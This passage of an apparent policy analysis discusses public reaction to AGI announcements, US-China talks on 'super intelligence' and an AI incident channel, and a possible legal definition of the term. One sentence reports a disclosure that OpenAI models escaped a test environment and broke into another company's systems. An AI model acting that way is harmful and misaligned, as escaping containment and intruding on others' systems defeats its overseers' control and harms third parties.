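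Siegler thought an announcement would feed the growing public backlash against AI, because people would read that AGI had arrived and find that their computers still couldn't arrange a relative's trip home from the airport. The effect may be small if, as Todd says, only about a tenth of the public know what AGI stands for.

Talk of superintelligence probably helped make AI a subject of talks between the American and Chinese presidents. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for discussing AI incidents. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*.

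Brockman and Huang may have had little to do with it. Governments already had more concrete reasons to talk, including OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. An incident channel is also useful whether or not either country believes in AGI, because officials only have to recognise an incident to use it.

The legal definition that Trump ordered could matter more than either announcement. A vague definition will do little harm if it only determines which word agencies print. But if Congress or a regulator later attaches duties, subsidies or export controls to "super intelligence", companies will have the same reason to fight over its meaning that Microsoft and OpenAI had.
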